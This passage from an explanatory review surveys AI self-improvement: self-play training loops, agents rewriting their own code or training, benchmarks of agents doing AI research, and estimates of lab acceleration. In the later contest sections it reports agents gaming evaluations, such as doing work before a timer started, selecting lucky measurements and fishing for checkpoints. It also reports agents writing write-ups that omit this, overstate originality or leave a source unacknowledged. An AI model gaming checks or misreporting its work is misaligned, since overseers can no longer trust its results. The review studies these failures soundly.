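which peaks when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, make this point about a rescaled version of the same reward.

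### Running a program to get the answer

In Absolute Zero, a single model writes short Python programs with inputs for them, then solves problems based on them. A computer runs each program twice and discards it if it crashes or gives different results. Each problem hides the program, its input or its output, and the model has to supply the missing part. If a program doubles a number and adds three, for instance, the model might have to predict the output for 5, find an input that gives 13, or write the program from a few examples. The computer checks the answer by running the code. The process started from one program that returns its input unchanged.

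Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model, in this way. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests, although the model had trained on no mathematics problems. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.2 points in programming and 10.9 in mathematics.

The programming model trained with Absolute Zero had a combined average of 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best rival trained on human-written problems. That rival, however, started from the ordinary model. When Absolute Zero also started from the ordinary model, it averaged 46.8%, slightly below the 48.6% that the rival reached with 57,000 human-written problems.

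Larger programming models gained more. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those in training, the smallest levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points. Random rewards can also raise Qwen's mathematics scores, so some of the larger gains may come from abilities that Qwen already had and that other kinds of training would also have brought out.

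Training the proposer to aim for the right difficulty contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and got problems by prompting the model, the ordinary Qwen model still reached 45.4%.

### Letting the solver vote

R-Zero has the solver answer each problem ten times and treats the most common answer as correct, so it doesn't need to run a program to check answers. In each round, the proposer trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 mathematics problems. The solver then trains for 15 steps on the problems for which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The proposer loses reward for writing near-copies of the same problem.

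The table gives three Qwen3 models' average scores on seven mathematics tests. The last row shows how many of the largest model's majority answers were right, according to Google's Gemini.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion weights | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
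| Majority answers that were right | | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

The largest of these models gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first round. An 8-billion-parameter model also improved most in the first round, rising from 48.6% to 52.4%, then to 53.2% in the second and 53.6% in the third.

As the problems got harder, the solver's vote was right less often. GPT-4o rated 79% of the answers correct in the first round and 63% in the third. Gemini was a stricter judge, but its ratings showed the same trend. Wrong answers may not be the main reason scores declined, though. The smallest model got worse after a round in which 71% of the answers were right, while the four-billion-weight model was still improving when 49% were right. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse.

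The size of the gain outside mathematics is unclear. The four-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on MMLU-Pro after training, but the paper reports its earlier score as 50.6% in one place and 37.4% in another. The gain was therefore either about 5 points or about 18. The two earlier scores could differ because badly formatted answers were graded differently.

R-Zero's problems were about as useful to this model as human ones. The model scored 49.0% when it trained on a labelled human collection instead. Two rounds of R-Zero before training on the human collection raised the score to 51.3%, but three rounds raised it only to 49.6%.

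*The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also combined invented questions with answers chosen by majority vote. Its system, Crescent, prompts a model for mathematics questions without showing it any examples, then discards questions that are too similar to one another. Training on the resulting data improved the model's mathematical reasoning and preserved its general performance. The data was also more effective for training weaker models than data that other methods had expanded from a starting set of problems.

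### Inserting bugs and repairing them

Wei and colleagues applied the loop to real software. One model with 32 billion weights, Meta's Code World Model before its reinforcement learning, acted as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it worked out how to run a project's tests, removed or reverted code so that some tests failed, and then weakened the tests to hide the bug. Automatic checks confirmed that the bug was real and that every changed file contributed to it. As solver, it saw which test requirements to restore and had to make all the original tests pass. Its failed repairs became new bugs for later attempts.

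Training lasted 150 steps on 512 processors. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. The model was still improving steadily, and throughout training it scored higher than a version trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play training never did, so the skill carried over to a new format. Both benchmarks cover only software, so the gains are weak evidence of improvement in other fields.

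Fresh bugs worked better than a stored collection from an earlier run. But rewarding the proposer for bugs of the right difficulty worked barely better than rewarding it for any valid bug. This agrees with Absolute Zero, where training the proposer added 1.4 points. In R-Zero, however, the four-billion-weight model reached only 45.0% with an untrained proposer. The proposer's instructions also mattered. When simply asked for bugs, it made trivial one-line changes that taught the solver little.

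### Different ways to learn from the same problems

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), an October study from Google, compared training methods on the same invented problems. Two small Gemma 4 models were given only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". Each model wrote a question, some reasoning and an answer. It kept the question only if it reached the same answer when it solved the question afresh and again after rewording it. It also dropped questions if every attempt matched its own answer.

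Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the generated answer, while GRPO rewards attempts that agree with it. On-policy self-training uses the answer as a hint. A second copy of the model, the teacher, sees the question $x$ together with the reasoning and answer $z$. The solver sees only the question and writes an attempt $y$ of $T$ tokens. Training then reduces

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_{\text{solver}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)$$

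where $D$ measures the difference between the two models' probabilities for the next token. The solver thus gets guidance at every token of its own attempt, whereas GRPO gives it one verdict at the end.

The table shows average scores on tests of knowledge, science and common sense, with school mathematics added when the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | GRPO | On-policy self-training |
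|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, answering directly | 38.3% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| E2B, reasoning first | 58.4% | 60.3% | 60.1% | 63.0% |
| E4B, answering directly | 46.1% | 50.9% | 47.3% | 52.2% |
| E4B, reasoning first | 71.3% | 72.2% | 71.3% | 76.0% |

The new method did slightly better with reasoning, and slightly worse without it, than a similar method that used human-written questions and answers. R-Zero, which the researchers reran on the same models, produced smaller gains in every case.

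The hint explains only part of the gain. E2B improved by 10.2 points on MMLU with the full hint and by 3.1 with none. Sick and colleagues tested the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the solver's and which is more accurate than the solver. When they switched off the filters and made 75% of the answers wrong, the model finished 3.3 points above its starting score, while fine-tuning left it 4.4 points below. The method is more robust to bad answers than fine-tuning, although the 3.3-point gain is close to what it gained with no hint.

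The topics matched the subjects of the tests, and each score for E2B came from a separate model trained for that test. One model trained on three of the subjects together gained 7.6 points on average, compared with 8.6 for the separate models. Its score on MATH-500, which none of the topics targeted, fell from 56.5% to 51.6%. When training used only the general knowledge and school mathematics topics, the score rose to 64.1%. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake the model makes consistently will pass their filters.

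### Why do these loops stall?

A proposer can earn its full reward without teaching the solver anything, whereas a Go player can increase its reward only by winning more games. Wei and colleagues give the example of a software test that passes at random a fixed share of the time, which makes the problem appear to have exactly the right difficulty even though no solver can get better at it. A proposer could also keep the difficulty ideal by making multiplication problems longer as the solver improves, but the solver would then practise only multiplication. Wei and colleagues recommend basing problems on varied real-world material and not training the proposer too far from its original instructions.

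*R-Diverse* (2026) found a milder version of this in R-Zero, whose questions could look different but exercise the same few skills. A method designed to prevent this kept improving for five rounds, while R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after three. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes other systems whose proposers drifted towards trivial or unsolvable tasks after a few rounds.

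*DARC* (2026) argues that training the proposer and solver together is inherently unstable. In its simplified model, a solver of ability $\phi$ solves a problem of difficulty $\tau$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\phi-\tau)})$. A proposer that aims for a 50% success rate must keep $\tau$ equal to $\phi$, so its target moves whenever the solver's ability changes. According to Wang and colleagues, once the solver has nothing more to learn from the problems, further training amounts to self-distillation.

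A study cited in the survey by Chen and colleagues attributes avoiding collapse to control over which problems enter the training set and a reward tied to something real. If either is missing, training usually collapses. An outside check provides such a reward but does not guarantee control over the problems.

### Formal mathematics

Formal mathematics has the strongest outside check. In a language such as Lean, a small program verifies every step of a proof, so a persuasive but invalid argument gets no reward. The model proposing problems also has less to do, because the same program can check a proof of any well-formed statement.

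AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for plane geometry, trained on theorems produced by a program rather than by people or a language model. The program generated random figures, and a deduction engine applied fixed rules of geometry to find what followed from them. For each conclusion, the program traced back the facts and steps behind it, which gave a theorem and its proof. Some proofs needed an extra point or line that the theorem did not mention. The language model learned from these proofs to suggest such additions, which the deduction engine could not make itself. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, report that the model trained from scratch on millions of these theorems and, together with the engine, solved 25 of 30 recent olympiad problems. The generator did not adapt to the model, so it was more a very good source of synthetic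 data than part of a self-improving loop.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which comes closer to AlphaZero. A network with three billion weights proposes proof steps, a tree search explores them, and the network learns from the attempts that Lean accepts. The network first trained on code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. Proofs don't all start from the same position, as games of Go do, so a Gemini model translated about a million human-written problems into 80 million Lean statements to practise on. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to disprove it. Training on these statements took about 80,000 chip-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

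When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it trained on variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions. In number theory, a variant might restrict a claim about all whole numbers to even ones. Training on the variants adapted the network to the original problem. On past olympiad problems and a set of university competition problems, this method solved 15 percentage points more of the problems than a 12-hour search on one chip.

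The extra training also used far more compute, up to hundreds of chip-days per problem. Increasing the search 360-fold, from two minutes to 12 hours, had already added just over ten points. If further search had kept helping at that rate, it might have supplied around ten of the 15 points. Hubert and colleagues say the variants often led to solutions that more search alone could not reach.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, after days of computing. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems, matching a silver medallist's score.

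Even a perfect proof checker does not ensure that the problems a model invents are worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for 200 rounds on 3,323 Lean problems, starting from a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover. Three copies of the model served as solver, proposer and guide. For each unsolved problem, the proposer wrote an easier related one. The guide scored the new problem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward was that score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

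Without the guide, over 80% of the invented problems became convoluted statements with several alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the originals. The solver had more solvable problems to train on but made less progress on the originals. According to curves fitted to the runs, it would eventually solve 67.1% of the originals with the guide and 65.5% without it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which used no invented problems, the projected share was about seven points lower than with the full method. An untrained proposer, like the fixed Gemini model that wrote AlphaProof's variants, helped less because the solver soon mastered its problems. Inventing problems without reference to the unsolved ones did not help.

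After 6.3 million attempts, the small prover had solved more of the original problems than a DeepSeek prover with 671 billion weights solved in four attempts at each. The comparison is very uneven, since 6.3 million is about 1,900 attempts per original problem, although some went to invented ones. The loop also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved. This is better evidence, but the loop had made eight million attempts, compared with four million for ordinary training.

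## Can AI agents improve training methods and their own code?

In the loops described so far, people wrote the program that generated the data, checked it and trained the model. An agent that can write software can also change that program. Some agents rewrite only the code around a model, such as its prompts and tools, and leave its weights unchanged. Others write text and train their own weights on it. In most of the recent tests, an agent tries to improve the training of a different, much smaller model. These tests require little enough compute to repeat, and researchers can compare the results with what people achieved on the same task.

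### Rewriting the program around a fixed model

A coding agent consists of a model and ordinary software that shows files to the model, runs its commands and returns the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and co-authors built in 2025, lets the agent rewrite that software. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical idea for a program that changes its own code only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

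The program keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a change, and the parent makes that change to its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

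An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $a_i$ is its score and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is more likely to be chosen. This keeps the search from spending all its time on the current leader.

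Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights stayed the same. For example, the agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and began making several attempts at a problem and choosing among them. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

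Two further runs tested which parts of the loop mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improved agents never modified themselves, the best score was 39%. When the program kept only the latest agent and no archive, the best score was 23%. The 11-point gap between 39% and the full loop's 50% suggests recursive improvement, in which better coding agents make better changes to their own code, but the search is so expensive that it is hard to repeat often enough to rule out luck.

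The starting agent was also very basic, and the final one did about as well as open-source agents that people had designed. Some of the gain came from making several attempts at each problem, which used more computation. The loop therefore automated engineering that people were already doing, and its gains are limited by what the fixed model can do with good tools.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

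Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar search on other programs. A Gemini model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the prompts for later proposals. It works on any problem for which someone can write such a test.

One such problem was speeding up code used to train Gemini itself. Large matrix multiplications have to be cut into blocks that fit on a chip, and the choice of blocks affects the speed. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing blocks that made the multiplications 23% faster on average than they were with the rule Google's engineers had written. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

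AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup cut the operation's time by about 19%. Since this reduced total training time by only 1%, the operation must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. Even eliminating it entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%. To save more, an agent has to improve many parts of the system or find a better way to train.

AlphaEvolve is a real case of a model speeding up the training of its successors, and a 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a large training run. But it was a small contribution to overall progress. Ho and colleagues tentatively estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for training sixfold each year, which amounts to a 1% improvement about every two days.

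### A model that writes its own training notes

In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and co-authors described in 2025, a model changes its own weights. It reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of facts that follow from the text. It then fine-tunes on the notes and answers questions about the passage without seeing it again.

The model also learns to write more useful notes. It writes several versions for each passage, and the training program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each version. The program keeps the notes that led to the best answers to the questions and trains the model to write more like them. The questions and answers come from a human-written collection, so the loop has a check from outside the model.

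With Qwen2.5-7B, the results for one passage at a time were as follows.

| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after two rounds of learning | 47.0% |

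Learning to write notes accounted for slightly more than half of the gain over the passage alone. The comparison with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, suggests that tailoring notes to what this particular model learns from can make up for having less general knowledge.

When SEAL's model was trained on one passage after another, keeping its updated weights each time, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell because the new training overwrote some of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The method is also slow. Testing each set of notes requires fine-tuning and evaluating a copy of the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds even at this size. SEAL shows that a model can learn to produce good training data for itself, but a model that updated itself continually would need a way to retain old knowledge.

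### Training another model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training by themselves. Each agent got a small pretrained model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. It got no starting code or data and had to choose its own method. The researchers used four models and seven benchmarks, and compared the agents' models with the versions the original developers had post-trained.

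In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions, starting from a test score of zero. It found a public set of exercises, wrote a filter to remove test problems and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, which produced a score of 28.7%, and used its remaining time for a somewhat longer training run that reached 37.3%.

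The table shows average scores across the four small models for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall. The "examples in prompt" column shows the original models' scores with a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training.

| Benchmark | Original model | Examples in prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
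| School mathematics | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Python functions | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Advanced science questions | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Contest mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The agent recovered 36% of the developers' gain over the original model's 7.5%, but only 15% of their gain over the 18.1% that a better prompt achieves. Nearly all of that 15% came from function calling. On the other six benchmarks, the agent's training did no better on average than a few examples in the prompt. The 36% figure relies on a weak baseline, a problem that also affected many results with random rewards.

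Agents sometimes train a model to score higher on a narrow task than its developers did. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. The agent had an easier goal, since it could sacrifice other abilities to raise one score, while Google needed a generally capable model. But the agents had only ten processor hours, and the developers used thousands.

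Agents improved quickly on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. The software around the model mattered too, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged about 20% in OpenAI's agent program and 7.7% in an open-source one.

### The NanoGPT speed contests

PostTrainBench compares agents with a general-purpose product. Speed contests give a cleaner comparison because people and agents try to improve the same measurement. The best-known contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss on web text as fast as possible.

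In an April 2026 review, METR counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors since May 2024, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. AI agents shared credit with humans for four of the records. The agents' improvements included faster low-level code and a better training schedule, and one agent discovered that a setting had had no effect in the compiled program for months. METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate in depth, and all four adapted or imported existing ideas.

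This is weak evidence that agents lack deep ideas, because most human records were also shallow or moderate, and those records accounted for a speed-up of about 21-fold. But people also produced Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights that was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. The record list omits failed attempts, how much compute the agents used, and how much their human partners directed them.

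METR then ran its own agents on the speedrun and proposed a way to compare them with people, the expenditure horizon. Let $A(x)$ be the improvement an agent achieves after spending $x$ dollars, and $H(x)$ the improvement people would achieve for the same money. The horizon is the budget $x^*$ at which

$$A(x^*) = H(x^*)$$

An agent's horizon is the budget at which it and people would achieve the same speed-up, with the agent achieving more on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for a 1% speed-up. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for its first $1,000, another 0.2% for the next $2,000, and nothing afterwards. People would also have gained 1.2% for $3,000, so the agent's horizon is $3,000.

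METR started six runs close to the human record and spent more than $10,000 on agents. The resulting horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. When METR re-tested the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, they were no faster than the starting program. Their apparent progress came from the agents selecting lucky measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their contributions.

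An agent that beats people on the first $1,000 of work can't stay ahead just by being run again for each further $1,000. METR compares it to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches and gets no more fruit once those are bare. The estimate for people is rough and counts labour, whereas experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more economical setup would not change the horizons dramatically. If agents became better value than people at every budget, the curves would no longer cross and the horizon would be meaningless.

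A larger contest in August 2026 started agents far behind the human record. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents began with a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Each agent had eight processors and no internet access. To claim a record, it had to train its program eight times on fixed random seeds and reach the target loss on average. The share of the gap that an agent closed is

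$$\frac{3290 - \text{steps}}{3290 - 2600}$$

The table gives the best run for six of the models.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

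These figures are favourable because most models had at least three runs and only the promising runs continued past the first day. Fable 5 took more than a week to double what it had achieved in a day. Still, it recovered about four-fifths of the human gain without help, and no earlier agent had come close to that.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published ones, and nearly every model proposed similar ideas. The models differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single failed run, or mistook a bug in their own code for proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, returned to old failures after the program had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

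The two contests' results are consistent if starting far behind makes the task easier. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap when known ideas were enough, but METR found that it was worth at most a few thousand dollars of human labour near the human record.

### A speed test at the record itself

In a smaller contest in July 2026, an agent beat the existing record. The task was to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, as fast as possible on one processor. The best known program took 1.98 seconds. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

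Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. When they started from an older program that took 2.59 seconds, they mostly shortened the training schedule. Fable 5 cut the record by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds. That improvement was about a third as large as the previous record's 22% improvement over the program before it.

Its main idea was to train on shrunken images first and full-size images later. This is a common technique for larger image datasets, but nobody had used it in a published CIFAR-10 record. Fable found some form of it in four of its five attempts. The other two models also listed the idea but never tried it.

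During the contest, the automatic timer had recorded a 22% improvement for Fable's best program. About two-thirds of that came from changes that raised the score without making training faster, such as doing part of the work before the clock started. Agents do this often enough that a reported gain is unreliable until someone checks how the agent got it. Rank and colleagues give a run the original model's score if a judge finds cheating, and Prime Intellect tightened its rules after agents in earlier experiments exploited the statistical test. A self-improvement loop without such checks would keep false improvements and build on them.

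### Rediscovering an unfamiliar method

Agents can do well in the speed contests by combining ideas they have read about. To test whether an agent can invent a method, researchers need a good one that it cannot have seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test from Epoch AI. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was too new to be in the training data of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent got 3,000 processor hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

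On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from outside the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both agents had inflated their scores by rerunning nearly identical training many times. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. A laboratory that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

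Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Newer models also failed to match SDPO, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several poor results. Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper's text.

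Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap in one contest and none in another, within a few months. The speedrun gives a clear score after a short training run, and the agent can draw on years of published tricks. Epoch's task had fewer known tricks left to apply. But one target method is a small sample. Owen and Bye also note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

A study of 936 agents also found their research less novel than human work, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. The agents spent 12 weeks on research in areas such as post-training and chose their own hypotheses. In blind comparisons, their papers scored higher than recent human papers on rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. In a smaller test described in AI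 as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

### When agents did better than people

Agents have beaten human researchers on some tasks with a clear score. One is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's unreliable labels. Researchers measure success by the share of the lost performance that a method recovers:

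$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's score, $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's score with correct labels, and $s$ is the score under the new method. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

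The agents worked a combined 800 hours, several times what two people can work in a week, and they were free to invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. A week is also a short time for a research problem. The result is still large, and the cost was within reach of a small research group.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had a stronger human baseline. Its staff had used more than 200,000 hours of processor time to find a good mixture of training data for models that handle images and text. An agent then used 11,000 hours to raise the average score from 58.8%, the result of the staff's best mixture, to 62.8%, with the model and training code held fixed. The agent started from the staff's findings, some of which it overturned, so the two compute figures are not directly comparable. The improvement matters because choosing data is a central part of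 training any model.

### Alibaba's 33 rounds

The most ambitious public claim of this kind came from Alibaba, which announced in September 2026 that Qwen3.8-Max, a far larger model with 2.4 trillion weights, had worked on its own training for more than a month without people. According to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026), the model set up the training process, made the data, designed the experiments and found the faults. It completed 33 "effective" rounds, a word that suggests Alibaba did not count every attempt. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave the new version a score of 45, up from 40.

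Alibaba credits the loop with only part of the five-point rise. ITHome (2026) attributes the rise to RSI, post-training and other techniques, and *Alibaba unveils roadmap on full-stack AI strategy* (2026) names "autonomous training optimisation and post-training techniques". Earlier that month, TMTPost's *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max* had reported a new version with special post-training for programming and office work. If that is the version that scored 45, a good part of the gain may come from that post-training.

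To isolate the loop's share, Alibaba would have to train four versions from the same starting weights. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Without the other techniques | With the other techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Without the loop | 40 | 44 |
| With the loop | 42 | 45 |

In this example, the loop adds two points by itself but only one on top of the other techniques, because it and they partly fix the same weaknesses. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to a company that would use the other techniques anyway. The versions without the loop should get the same amount of compute, spent on an ordinary training recipe, and each version would need repeated runs.

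Even this would not establish that the improvement was recursive. To test that, Alibaba could run the later rounds twice, once with the updated model in charge and once with the original. If the updated model made larger gains from the same starting point, that would mean the earlier rounds had made it a better trainer. Scores for each of the 33 rounds would also help, because they would show whether the gains stopped after the first few, as in many of the smaller loops.

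Alibaba's other demonstrations make the claim more plausible but don't settle it. The Decoder describes a separate five-day experiment in which, by the company's account, Qwen3.8-Max used only the text of a paper on selecting training data to reproduce all six of its main results. The model then tested 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME 2024. The reproduction is more impressive than this gain, which amounts to less than one of the contest's 30 problems. The best of 18 ideas will also tend to look better than it is.

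Controls are expensive at this scale. A-EVO-Lab, which ran an automated training loop on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, notes that feedback in small contests arrives in minutes, so an agent can try almost anything. In large runs, feedback takes hours or days and is often noisy, so the agent has to choose a few ideas. A-EVO-Lab also had no human recipe to compare its results with. The clearest measurements of what agents can do therefore come from small models, while the claims that matter most for the next generation of AI come from large-model runs without a control.

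## Is AI speeding up progress at the leading laboratories?

Alibaba's claim is hard to judge because nobody trained a version of the model without the loop. Other leading laboratories have the same problem, since none can repeat the past year without AI agents. Researchers therefore compare the pace of progress before and after agents became useful, and check what else changed.

### Comparing two slopes

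The comparison needs a capability index such as the ECI, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, chooses a dividing date $T$, and fits a straight line on each side:

$$C(t) = \begin{cases} C_T + b_1\,(t-T) & \text{before } T\\ C_T + J + b_2\,(t-T) & \text{after } T \end{cases}$$

$C_T$ is the score that the earlier line reaches at $T$. The slopes $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the points gained per year before and after $T$, and $J$ is a sudden jump, which the simplest version of the analysis sets to zero. The acceleration is the ratio $b_2/b_1$. If models gained 15 points a year before $T$ and 29 afterwards, progress is 1.9 times as fast.

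The analyst then divides the extra 14 points a year among the possible causes:

$$b_2 - b_1 = \Delta_{\text{compute}} + \Delta_{\text{people}} + \Delta_{\text{AI}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}$$

Each term is the change in what that input adds per year. If training compute grew fourfold a year in both periods, it probably contributed a good deal to progress in both, but it explains none of the difference in their rates of progress. The same is true of a research staff that grows at a constant rate.

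### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses this method with far better data than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, headcounts, staff surveys, and figures on code and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

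METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval comes from one way of doing the analysis, and METR's alternative choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. From all the evidence they had seen, most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

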